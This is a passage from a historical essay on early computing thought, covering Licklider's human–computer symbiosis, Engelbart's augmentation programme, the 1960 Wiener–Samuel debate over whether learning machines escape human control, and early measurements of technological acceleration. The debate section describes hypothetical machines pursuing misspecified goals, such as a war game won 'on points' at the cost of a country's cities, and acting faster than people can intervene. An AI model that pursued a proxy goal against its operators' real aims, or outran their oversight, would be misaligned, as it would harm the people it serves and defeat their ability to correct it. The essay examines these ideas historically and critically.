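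The computer would also need a very large memory. Licklider thought storing a good part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. He expected computers to hold references and numerical results while the rest stayed in books. This was too cautious, since a disk that holds tens of trillions of bits now costs a few hundred dollars, and most new scientific papers can be read in full on a screen.

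Licklider described a way to find things in a large memory, called "trie memory", which his colleague Edward Fredkin had invented. The machine stores a name one letter at a time, and each letter points to where the next is stored. "Egan" and "Egbert" share the path for E and G and then separate. Finding a ten-letter name takes ten steps, however many names the machine holds, while searching an unsorted list of a million names would take 500,000 steps on average. A user who had forgotten Egan's initials could go back a step or two and see which Egans were there. Programmers still use tries, for example to complete words as people type.

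Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to cooperation between people and computers. People tell one another what they want to achieve, but they have to tell a computer every step to take. Borrowing the idea of feedback from Wiener, Licklider said that travellers from Boston to Los Angeles don't plan every turn but keep reducing the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog". He saw two ways for computers to accept goals. Researchers could write programs that worked out their own procedures, though these had so far succeeded only in demonstrations. Or they could write many small programs that a user could call up by name and join together. He thought the second method was simpler but that people had neglected it.

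Input and output were the least advanced of all. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, but Licklider wanted something as convenient as a pencil and doodle pad. The user would sketch a graph or write an equation on a screen, and the computer would immediately replace it with a tidy version.

He also considered speech, because he did not think anyone could take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing, although company presidents did later learn. He reported that several organisations would gladly agree to build a machine that recognised 2,000 clearly spoken words within five years. They were far too optimistic. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a five-year programme in 1971 with a target of only 1,000 words, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system reached it in 1976.

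### An interim of 10 or 500 years

Licklider gave some work to people, but he thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of what it does. Herbert Gelernter's program at IBM was already proving geometry theorems at about the speed of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. Licklider therefore proposed to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts" for artificial intelligence by conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The concession was partly tactical, but the bracketed "other" shows that he counted himself among the enthusiasts.

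Licklider expected a fairly long interim before then, during which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He took his dates from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500".

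If development of the human–machine partnership ended in 1965, Licklider's interim could finish at any time between 1975 and 2465, so almost no outcome by 2026 could prove him wrong. He borrowed the date behind the fifteen years and immediately said how little he trusted it, so the fifteen years should not be read as his prediction. His practical argument does not depend on the date, because even ten years of the partnership might justify five years of work on it, especially if those ten were the most creative in history, as he hoped.

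Licklider did not consider what people should do as the interim ended. If machines alone become better at thinking, a person who insists on judging every result may make the partnership slower and its answers worse. People may still want to keep the decision for themselves, but they would need a reason other than performance, which was almost the only justification Licklider gave for symbiosis.

### Engelbart's lasting programme

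Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, read Bush's article in 1945 while serving in the Navy. In 1962 he wrote to Bush about his own plans in the *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*. He said he had met with "almost nothing but negative reactions" for years, but that the response had recently improved. The Air Force was by then paying for half his time.

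In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report he finished that October, Engelbart (1962) defined his subject as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted a way of life in which hunches and trial and error had a place beside powerful concepts and electronic equipment, rather than "isolated clever tricks".

His main illustration was an architect who designs a building at a screen three feet across. The architect types in the thickness of the floor and the height of the walls, and the building appears on its hillside. The computer, his "clerk", calculates that one window will reflect the sun strongly onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. It also simulates the occupants' day to show where they will get in one another's way. The architect makes every design choice and sees the consequences as he works. The finished design goes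 onto a tape with the reasoning behind it, so that a builder or client can explore it and add notes.

Engelbart thought the computer was only part of what the architect needed. He listed four means by which people extend their abilities: artifacts, language, methods and training. An artifact such as a car is useless to someone who has never learned to drive in traffic. Changing one of the four also makes it worthwhile to change the others. For example, he imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage of an old draft into a new one. At first, its owner would save some typing. Later he might write down his thoughts in any order and rearrange them, and then keep more elaborate notes because they were easy to update.

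Engelbart adopted Ashby's term "intelligence amplification", after first rejecting it, but gave it a different meaning. Ashby's amplifier was a machine more intelligent than its designer. In Engelbart's version, the extra intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person and his tools, and nobody's native intelligence had to increase. He believed that intelligence seldom limited a person's effectiveness. Licklider had noticed something similar about his own choice of problems, though neither man had much evidence for it.

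Engelbart set no end date for augmentation and expected it to keep improving until every relevant discipline, from engineering to the social sciences, had stopped advancing. Licklider, by contrast, had asked for five years to develop a partnership that machines might later make unnecessary. Engelbart planned to make the quickest gains first and use them to make the next ones. He would start by helping computer programmers, who could then write better tools for themselves and others.

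Licklider's and Engelbart's plans agree about what to build in the 1960s but differ over what happens if a machine can one day do better without the person. Engelbart's framework treats the person as one of the system's components, so every improvement he describes improves people's abilities. That is a choice of goal, not evidence that a system with a person in it will always outperform one without, and Licklider had conceded that it might not. But if the purpose is for people to understand their own problems, as Engelbart's definition suggests, a machine that solves them alone only partly achieves it.

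### What was built

Licklider became head of computing research at ARPA in October 1962, which gave him the money to work on his own list of prerequisites. Fernando Corbató and his colleagues at MIT had already demonstrated a time-sharing system in November 1961, but Licklider funded much larger ones, above all Project MAC, which started at MIT in 1963. He also supported Engelbart's work.

In April 1963 Licklider sent a memorandum to the researchers he was funding, addressing them as members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network". He wanted them to think about how their machines could use one another's programs and data. He left ARPA in 1964, and his successors built the network as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Its first message went from the University of California, Los Angeles, to Engelbart's laboratory on 29 October 1969, and the receiving computer crashed after two letters.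 Licklider had predicted a network of computing centres within ten or fifteen years, and this one existed after nine and a half.

This success is weaker evidence of Licklider's foresight than it seems, because he had helped to pay for it. He was also wrong about how long people would need to share computers. From the late 1970s, cheap microprocessors made it possible to give one person a whole computer, even if it sat idle while its user thought. The network part of his plan lasted longer than the sharing.

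Engelbart demonstrated his system live for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. He edited text on a screen, collapsed a long list to its headings, and jumped from one document to another through links. He pointed at things with a small wooden box on wheels, which his team called a mouse. A colleague about thirty miles away appeared on the screen by video and worked with him on the same text. People later named the demonstration the "Mother of All Demos".

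The organisation that looks after Engelbart's papers complains mildly, in *A Vision for Humanity*, that most of his awards were for technology, when his main concern was improving people's collective ability to solve problems. Buyers also favoured the technology. Of his four means, they readily bought the artifacts, but few wanted the training. Xerox and then Apple put the mouse into computers that beginners could use within minutes. Engelbart had paired it with a keyset, five piano-like keys on which the other hand typed letters and commands as chords. The keyset was fast but took practice, and according to the notes to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, it never became as popular as the mouse.

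## Wiener and Samuel on whether machines can escape control, 1959–1964

Licklider and Engelbart both relied on a person to see the computer's results and correct its course. On 27 December 1959, at a scientific meeting in Chicago, Wiener lectured on what happens when the person cannot keep up. *Science* printed a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960, two months after Licklider's paper. Wiener's main evidence was Samuel's checkers program. Samuel disagreed with Wiener's interpretation of it, and in September he published a reply in the same journal with the word "refutation" in its title.

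### How the checkers program learned

Samuel completed his first checkers program on the 701, one of IBM's earliest computers. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., said a demonstration would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and it did. By 1959 Samuel had a version that improved with practice.

No computer of the time could play checkers by following every line of play to the end. Samuel estimated that this would mean considering about 10<sup>40</sup> moves, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three billion moves a second. His program looked only a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well.

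The score was a weighted sum. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener illustrated such a sum with three considerations: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose their weights are 9, 4 and 4. A move that gains one unit of command scores 9, and a move that gains two units of mobility and one piece scores 4 × 2 + 4 × 1, or 12, so the program chooses the second. If the weights change to 10, 3 and 2, the first move scores 10 and the second scores 8, so the program switches to the first, although nobody has told it to prefer that move.

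Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler one, the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them. If a stored position turned up three moves ahead in a later game, its score already reflected a search of three further moves, so the program could in effect look six moves ahead without extra work.

In the second kind of learning, the program compared its quick score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and if the two differed, it adjusted its weights to bring the quick score closer to the other. It practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version won, the copy took over its weights. If the learning version lost too often, it changed its own weights drastically. Samuel supplied 38 considerations, and the program used 16 at a time, dropping the least useful and trying others from the list.

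Samuel fixed the weight the program gave to being ahead in pieces, because otherwise it could have made its estimates agree with one another without getting any better at winning. He supplied the rules, the list of considerations, the method of adjustment and a rough measure of success, but not the final weights of the other considerations, and he did not know what those would be.

Samuel reported in 1959 that after 8 or 10 hours of play his checkers program could play better than he could. This was a modest achievement, because Samuel was no expert, and Wiener acknowledged in 1964 that Samuel could win again with a little instruction and practice. The program took a game from a strong American player in 1962, but in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two of the best players in the world. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* overstates the program's strength when it describes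 its play as championship level.

### Understanding that arrives too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People took this belief to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

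Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, eventually understand everything their machines did. But a machine might finish its task long before they understood what it was doing, and their criticism would then come too late to matter. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and stop. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to develop in step with what the machines can do.

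Learning makes this harder. A program with fixed weights seems rigid to its opponent, who can beat it repeatedly with the same trick. If the program revises its weights, it may stop losing to that trick, but its designer no longer knows exactly what policy it is following. Wiener said that checkers programs had escaped from "completely effective control" because they clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, about twice Samuel's own figure.

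That conclusion is too strong. Samuel could not predict the program's next move, but he knew it would make only legal moves and play to win. He could also switch it off at any time. If a designer loses to his own program, that is evidence that he cannot foresee its choices. He loses control only if those choices do harm he would want to stop but cannot stop in time.

Wiener used the idea of feedback to argue that a person controlling a machine needs both a way to change its course and the information to know when to do so. He gave the example of locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder in which a patient may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his legs. Similarly, someone may have the off switch within reach but learn too late that it was time to use it.

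Wiener's plainest example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. It keeps making bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. If, for example, the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 80,000, an owner who checks his stock once a week will find 140,000 unsold bottles and can slow the machines. If he first checks after six months, he will find more than 3.6 million.

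The factory owner made two mistakes. He asked for bottles when he wanted profit, and he set up the factory so that he learned the results too late. Avoiding either would probably have saved him. His machinery did not learn and was not cleverer than he was, so the danger in this example came entirely from the instructions and the delay.

### Winning on points

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to start a nuclear war. They could not learn this from experience, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there had been enough nuclear wars to teach them. Weapons were also changing so quickly that any lessons would soon be out of date. The machines would therefore have to practise on war games, with rules for deciding who had won. If those rules did not match what a country actually wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points"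 and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival.

Suppose the rules award one point for every enemy city destroyed and deduct nothing for cities lost. A plan that destroys 100 enemy cities and loses 90 of one's own scores 100, while peace scores nothing. If the rules also deduct a point for each city lost, the war scores 10, and the machine still chooses it. Peace scores higher only if losing a city counts for more than about 1.11 times as much as destroying one. Whoever writes the rules must therefore include their own survival and give it enough weight.

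Wiener returned to this example in 1964 and explained why the rules were likely to be wrong. Officers who had fought in several similar wars could judge whether a game was realistic, but nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The damage could only be guessed at, and he thought generals, missile companies and others who stood to gain from preparing for war would prefer the lower guesses.

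Wiener connected these cases with the monkey's paw, which he had already used in 1949 to illustrate wishes that come true in a terrible way. In his best-known statement of the problem, he wrote in the 1960 article that before starting such a machine, people had better check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not just a "colorful imitation of it". The computer scientist Stuart Russell later based an argument about AI on this sentence.

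The first half of the sentence limits Wiener's warning to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people do not have the information to intervene before the action is complete. If people can see a result forming and change it, they can start with a poorly stated purpose and improve it, as Licklider wanted his users to do.

### The intelligent slave

Wiener had earlier used a comparison with slavery to discuss wages. In 1960 he argued instead that a slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and completely obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers had dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. He wrote that as machines became more capable, the takeover Butler had imagined would come nearer.

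The Greek slave is the weakest of Wiener's examples. A slave had wishes of his own before he was captured, and he used his intelligence to pursue them. Intelligence alone would not have given him a reason to resist. The comparison applies to machines only if they can also have aims that conflict with their owner's, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get them. The bottle factory could go wrong without such aims.

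He was also more cautious about machine intelligence than the passage suggests. He thought the brain was a much better controller in the higher areas of logic, because it could change itself into a new machine. He expected people to remain superior at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied on 16 September 1960. In the passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives a fuller version of the last clause, which includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel added that scientists, and not just the man in the street, had held this view since Charles Babbage's time.

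Samuel held that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has laid down. A program might change those rules, or even design another machine, but only after somebody had told it how to proceed. Anyone who believed otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

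Samuel accepted Wiener's condition about purposes, but he thought it was obvious. Someone who wants a house at 70 degrees in the morning should set the thermostat to 70, not 32. He can then sleep without worrying that the thermostat will decide it prefers 32.

### Does the danger need a will?

Samuel's argument is a good answer to Wiener's example of the slave. A machine with no wishes of its own has no reason to dominate its owner, however intelligent it is. Wiener had invited this reply by writing about slaves, genies and Butler's machines.

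But in both the bottle factory and the war game, the machine does exactly what its programmer specified, so neither example depends on the machine having a will. Samuel's own account of subsidiary intentions describes how the harm would come about. A programmer specifies victory on points, and the machine works out that it can win by sacrificing the cities. Samuel could correctly say that this plan was implicit in the rules, but that would not prevent the harm.

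"Put in" also has two meanings here, since a programmer can determine a result with or without knowing what it will be. A person who writes a correct program for calculating pi has determined what it will give as the billionth digit, but he does not know that digit until the program has run. Samuel had likewise determined his checkers program's weights without knowing them in advance. That is enough for Wiener's argument, because a person can be harmed by a consequence of his own instructions that he has not foreseen.

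Wiener had said almost the same thing as Samuel about the will. In an earlier paper on automatic machinery, he wrote that the dangers came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from "an independent will and purpose". Samuel (1981) quoted this passage and said its conclusion was still valid.

Wiener and Samuel did disagree about how hard it is to state a purpose. A thermostat is an easy case because its owner wants a particular temperature, the device measures temperature directly, and an owner who chooses badly will notice and can change the setting. Few people can reduce what they want from a war to a number, and they may not be able to correct a mistake. Most industrial uses of computers in 1960 were closer to the thermostat, so Samuel had good reason to be calm about the machines he knew. He did not show that people should stay calm as they gave machines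 larger decisions.

Samuel allowed one possible exception, for proposed machines made of networks of artificial nerve cells. Their makers would not know the internal connections, so the machines would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. He thought the networks of the time were far too small to matter, but wrote that practical ones would need much closer study than he or Wiener had been able to give them. The language models of 2026 are very large networks of artificial neurons. Their developers can see the strength of every connection, which Samuel did not expect, but they still cannot fully explain from those numbers why a model behaves as it does.

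### Other opinions, and Samuel's later ones

Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, and newspapers treated his view as the company's. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from 1960 with a headline reporting that IBM experts saw no threat from electronic brains. IBM had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but that doesn't affect whether Samuel's argument was correct.

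Paul Armer, who ran computing research at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, wrote a survey of opinion called *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*. A bibliography posted by Ptak (2011) dates the RAND version to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply. *Datamation* magazine published the survey in March 1963.

Armer collected arguments rather than polling scientists, so his paper doesn't show how many of them agreed with Wiener. He also wanted to create a better climate for research on intelligent machines. He preferred to think of intelligence as a matter of degree, and compared machines that think differently from people to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. Most of the hostility he answered came from people who denied that a machine could be intelligent. Wiener belonged in neither camp, because he expected machines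 to become more capable and that worried him.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He also expected it to reduce technological unemployment, the opposite of what Wiener had been predicting since the 1940s.

Nearly twenty years later, Pesi Masani, the mathematician editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on Wiener's earlier paper. In drafts from March 1981, Samuel praised that paper as level-headed but accused Wiener of developing, later in life, an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and gave the 1960 article as his example. In one draft he said that people who followed Wiener's view were doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". He told Masani that disagreeing so much had made it very difficult to write a satisfactory review.

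Samuel's accusation about man's failings is odd, because Wiener blamed people too. In his examples, programmers write foolish rules and a factory owner forgets to check the stock. Samuel seems to have mistaken Wiener's criticism, which was mostly of the computer's users, for criticism of the computer itself.

Samuel had better evidence against Wiener's forecasts. He noted that the automatic factory had come more slowly than Wiener expected, partly because even menial factory work depends on vision, which engineers had found very hard to reproduce. Computers had instead spread through offices, doing information work that Wiener had thought they would do badly. Samuel believed computers would already be replacing more office workers than factory workers if the growing economy had not needed so much more data processing.

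He also wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". In November 1979, computers at the American air-defence command displayed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had got into the live system. Officers checked with radar stations and satellites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Samuel would have pointed out that no machine had a will, but the officers stayed in control because they had a separate source of information and enough time to use it. Wiener thought a machine's speed could take away both.

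### Fast machines and slow people

Wiener thought one of the chief dangers of learning machines was that people and computers work on different time scales and "do not gear together without serious difficulties". Licklider saw the same difference mainly as a problem of cost, which time-sharing would spread over many users.

Licklider and Wiener were thinking of different uses of computers. Licklider's scientist draws a graph, considers it for five minutes and types a new request. His problem does not change during those five minutes, so the computer's speed does him no harm. Wiener's machines control something that continues while a person thinks, such as a production line or a war. Sharing a computer among several users reduces the cost of the time it spends waiting for each of them, but it does not help when a delay does harm.

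Samuel's figure for the difference in speed shows how large the difficulty could be. In 1981 he credited the computer with a millionfold speed advantage over the brain and listed this among its blessings. At that ratio, a person would need 19 years to follow ten minutes of a computer's work step by step. People usually check the result instead, which is much quicker when the result is a graph or a finished game of checkers, but seeing the result is not a useful check on a decision to launch missiles.

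Licklider's military example falls between these cases. His commander works with the computer as a partner but may have only ten minutes to decide, because the enemy sets the pace. Licklider's remedy, a faster conversation with the computer, works only where people can still set the pace. It would help the commander up to a point, but if the enemy also used computers and the ten minutes became ten seconds, he would have to either accept the machine's proposal without judging it or lose.

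Wiener saw that people could also be the faster side of the mismatch. Fifty years in science are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist contributes to a process whose results he will mostly never see. He too lacks timely feedback about whether the process serves the ends he cares about. Wiener still thought that incomplete knowledge was better than none, but he called it naive to assume that the faster people rushed to use their new powers, the better.

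### What to leave to people

In 1964 Wiener turned from the danger to how people and computers should divide work. His rule, adapted from the Gospels, was "Render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer what belongs to the computer. He thought this meant rejecting both the belief that any mechanical help with thinking degraded people and what he called "gadget worship". He found the latter in profit-driven businesses and in communist countries.

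Wiener described the gadget worshipper as someone who is impatient with human unpredictability and delighted to find a subordinate that never answers back. He suspected that this person also wants to shift the blame for a terrible decision onto something else, and he compared this with the custom of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. A machine suits this purpose especially well because it seems objective and its users may not fully understand it.

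Wiener judged whether a machine could do a task alone by whether the task had a clear, objective standard of success. Checkers has one, since even a child can see who has won. Without such a standard, he wrote, a machine has nothing to learn from, and the work resembles the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs and the Queen keeps changing the rules.

Translation was his main example of work without a simple standard. He suggested a partial test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates it back, and someone compares the result with the original. He knew that passing was not enough, because two machines that both left the text in English would also pass. He saw no prospect of complete formal rules for good translation, so he wanted an expert to teach the machine by correcting it. The machine could also offer many versions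 of each sentence for the expert to choose from.

He applied the same reasoning to medicine. A computer could pick out facts that might matter in diagnosing a patient, but the doctor should complete the diagnosis. A machine that diagnosed patients by a fixed policy, with no doctor involved, would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

Wiener thought people's chief advantage over computers was that they could work with vague ideas that a computer would reject as formless. He connected this with the size of the brain's parts. The smallest transistor he could buy took up about a million times as much space as a nerve cell, so he estimated that a computer equivalent to the brain would fill a sphere some thirty feet across, even if it were packed as tightly as a brain. That reason no longer holds, because a single large chip now has more transistors than the brain has nerve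 cells, though a nerve cell does much more than a transistor. Computers can also now produce passable poems and pictures from vague requests.

Wiener wanted people to still be able to take over from machines. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use if he found himself "driving smack into a tree". This fits badly with his earlier warning, in 1960, that people might react too slowly to stop a car. A handle would help only a passenger who was watching the road and had time to pull it, and Fitts and his colleagues had already explained why a bored observer makes a poor emergency controller.

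Wiener was also doubtful about "failsafe" devices, which engineers design so that a breakdown does little harm. A pump, for example, can be designed to empty itself when it breaks instead of exploding. This works when the designer knows what might go wrong. But he thought the greatest dangers might not look like dangers until they had arrived, so he considered failsafe design necessary but not sufficient.

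Wiener's most promising example was an artificial hand. A man who has lost his hand at the wrist still has most of the muscles that used to move it, and they produce small electrical signals when he tenses them. Electrodes can pick up these signals to control motors in the new hand. Pressure gauges in its fingers can drive vibrators on the skin of his arm, so he learns to feel what he is holding. The man decides what to grasp and finds out at once whether his grip is too tight. None of Wiener's other proposals gave feedback this quickly. A doctor, for example, may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

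Wiener wrote that people would have to keep reconsidering the division of work between people and machines as science and society changed. He allowed that a translating machine might one day learn enough to manage without its teacher, apart from an occasional refresher course. But he did not say how the teacher would know the machine was ready, and Licklider's plan had the same gap.

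## Was technology really accelerating? Measurements up to 1966

Wiener feared that machines would become too fast for their owners, and von Neumann feared that technology had outgrown the earth. Both fears depended partly on how quickly technology was improving. Von Neumann wrote in *Fortune* that it was still accelerating, but he gave no figures. Others had been trying to produce them for half a century, and in 1966 an American presidential commission reported on the question.

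"Acceleration" can mean that the yearly increase gets larger or, in a stronger sense, that the doubling time gets shorter. Exponential growth in coal output accelerates only in the first sense, because it adds more tons each year at a constant percentage rate.

### Henry Adams and the law of squares

The historian Henry Adams first judged progress by the horsepower of ocean steamers. He expected it to reach a limit as coal ran out, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*. Then he saw the dynamos at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair and began to anticipate "infinite costless energy within a generation". In 1955, von Neumann made a more cautious version of that forecast.

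In "A Law of Acceleration" (Adams, 1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Henry Adams estimated that the power the world obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. He also estimated that engines got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840. The tonnage therefore had to grow only 16 to 21 times, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years.

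Adams tested the ten-year figure on steamships. In 1905 a steamship could cross the Atlantic with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that for every decade back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough, though he did not compare it with an actual ship. The *Great Western*, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1838, had about 750 horsepower, so ten years was a respectable guess, but the doubling time was nearer twelve and a half.

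But these figures describe steady exponential growth. To show that the growth rate itself was rising, Adams needed slower growth before 1800, and he had no statistics for it. He suggested assuming a doubling time of fifty or twenty-five years for the eighteenth century, since "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". This assumes what he was trying to show. He then proposed that the force attracting the human mind squared itself from one century to the next, and conceded that any other formula would do as well.

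Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) used squares and square roots to calculate the lengths of historical phases. He defined the phases by how people understood force, by analogy with ice, water and steam. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the religious phase before it would have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The electric phase would last the square root of 300, which he took as seventeen and a half years, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase would last the square root of that, or about four years, and thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

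Adams considered what would happen if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years. The final phase would then end in about 2025, and he called the difference to that phase negligible. Its length does change little, from about four years to four and a half, but its end moves by more than a century.

A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The phase after that would last less than eight months, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. The rule also gives no final date, unlike hyperbolic growth. Adams stopped after the fourth phase, but repeated square roots of 300 shrink towards one and never go below it, so the rule allows endless further phases of a little over a year each.

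Adams did say that he was only imagining an ideal case and that physicists would have to supply the real values. His coal estimate is easier to test. If the power people used had doubled every ten years, it would have grown 1,024-fold during the twentieth century. World energy use grew about tenfold, and better engines made up only a small part of the difference. The idea still kept its appeal. In *The Big Change*, the journalist Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) opened a chapter called "Faster, Faster" with Adams's law.

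### Bombs, computers and scientific papers

In 1946 Hornell Hart, a sociologist at Duke University, published "Technological Acceleration and the Atomic Bomb". Academic Influence's *Hornell Hart* lists "Logistic Social Trends" among his works from 1945. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It begins like exponential growth, then levels off as it nears a ceiling. A long acceleration can be made up of many such curves, if a new technology starts to climb as the old one flattens.

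Explosives are an extreme case. The Hiroshima bomb was about two thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war, so a curve of the most powerful weapons jumps in 1945. That curve does not show how fast farming or medicine was improving.

Computers also improved very rapidly. In "Defense in Atomic War", von Neumann estimated a thousandfold gain in ten years "in certain respects". He also knew of one case where the gain since 1946 had been three or four thousandfold, which works out to a doubling about every nine months.

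Von Neumann probably reached a thousandfold by combining speed with memory or by counting the growing number of machines. He cannot have meant the speed of a single machine, which rose only eightfold, or three doublings in nine years, from ENIAC's 5,000 additions a second in 1946 to about 40,000 for the IBM 704, which customers began to receive in 1955. Memory grew about 200-fold, from ENIAC's twenty numbers to 4,096 in the smallest 704. Speed, memory and the number of machines are all reasonable measures of computing capacity, but their doubling times differ by years.

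Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, applied the same kind of counting to science itself in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that the number of scientific journals had grown tenfold every fifty years since the eighteenth century, doubling about every fifteen years. The number of scientists had grown at a similar rate.

Price used this to explain a popular statistic of the time, that most of the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. If the total number of scientists doubles every fifteen years and a scientist works for 45, the total doubles three times during a career, growing eightfold. By the end of that career, seven out of eight scientists who have ever worked are contemporaries. This fraction stays the same as long as the doubling time does, so a scientist in 1763 could have said the same thing, and the statistic didn't show that the 1960s were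 exceptional. Price saw this and concluded that science had always seemed new to the people doing it.

He also saw that the growth had to slow. The population was doubling only about every fifty years, so if the number of scientists kept growing at its old rate, within a century there would be two for every man, woman, child and dog. He expected science to follow a logistic curve and thought the slowdown might already have begun. Price took the absurd result as a reason to expect a different curve, whereas von Foerster and his students had extended their population curve to infinity three years earlier.

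He was right about research spending, at least for a while. American spending on research and development peaked at just under 3 per cent of national income in 1964, and that share then fell for more than a decade. But the number of scientific papers still doubles roughly every fifteen years, partly because countries that published little in 1963 now publish a great deal.

Price's estimates of growth also depended on what he counted. He estimated that the number of engineers in the United States doubled every ten years, journals every fifteen, and important discoveries every twenty. If so, science needed more and more people and publications for each important discovery.

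### The automation debate

American unemployment was above 5 per cent in every year from 1958 to 1964, and many people blamed machines, which Wiener had predicted would put people out of work. In a 1962 pamphlet, the social scientist Donald Michael used "cybernation" to mean automation and computers together. According to Daniel Bell, a sociologist who attacked the pamphlet in The New York Review of Books, Michael held that technological change was accelerating and that its economic effects would break radically with the past.

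In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights. The group thought machines would soon produce so much with so little labour that jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income, and it proposed guaranteeing everyone an income. The White House replied that the President had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. That plan predated the memorandum. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a senator dated related proposals to July 1963 and the bill for the commission to 10 March 1964, twelve days before the memorandum.

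Sceptics thought the alarmists had mistaken what computers could do for what businesses were doing with them. Charles Silberman, an editor at *Fortune*, looked for automated factories in 1965 and found far fewer than the debate had led readers to expect. In *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), his colleague Gilbert Burck thought the computer would merely allow the American economy to maintain its long-run growth rate. This was still a large claim, because it implies that growth would have slowed without computers.

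Bell's main objection was that Michael had confused particular industries with the whole economy. If automation were replacing people on a large scale, output per worker would be rising much faster than before, and it was not. He also cited a government survey of ten federal agencies, where data-processing machines had affected the work of 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines had displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2 per cent of those, or about 32 people, had lost their jobs. Bell attributed this to the steady demand for government staff. The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out people the agencies would have hired without the machines.

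He borrowed another argument from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, an employer gains most by using the computers for arithmetic. The share of bookkeepers then falls and the share of stenographers rises. People move to the work where machines have the smallest advantage, so Simon could expect machines to think without also expecting mass unemployment.

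The labour economist Ben Seligman was not persuaded. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, he wrote that national output had recently grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for those who most needed them, such as the young and the unskilled. He doubted that car, steel and clothing factories, whose markets were mature, could increase sales enough to rehire the workers they no longer needed.

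### What the Commission measured

Only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists, one of them Robert Solow of MIT. Bell was also a member, so he was not neutral when he told his readers in 1965 what the commission was about to conclude. Walter Reuther, the union president whom Wiener had warned in 1949, was another member. Thomas J. Watson Jr. took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company, IBM, made them.

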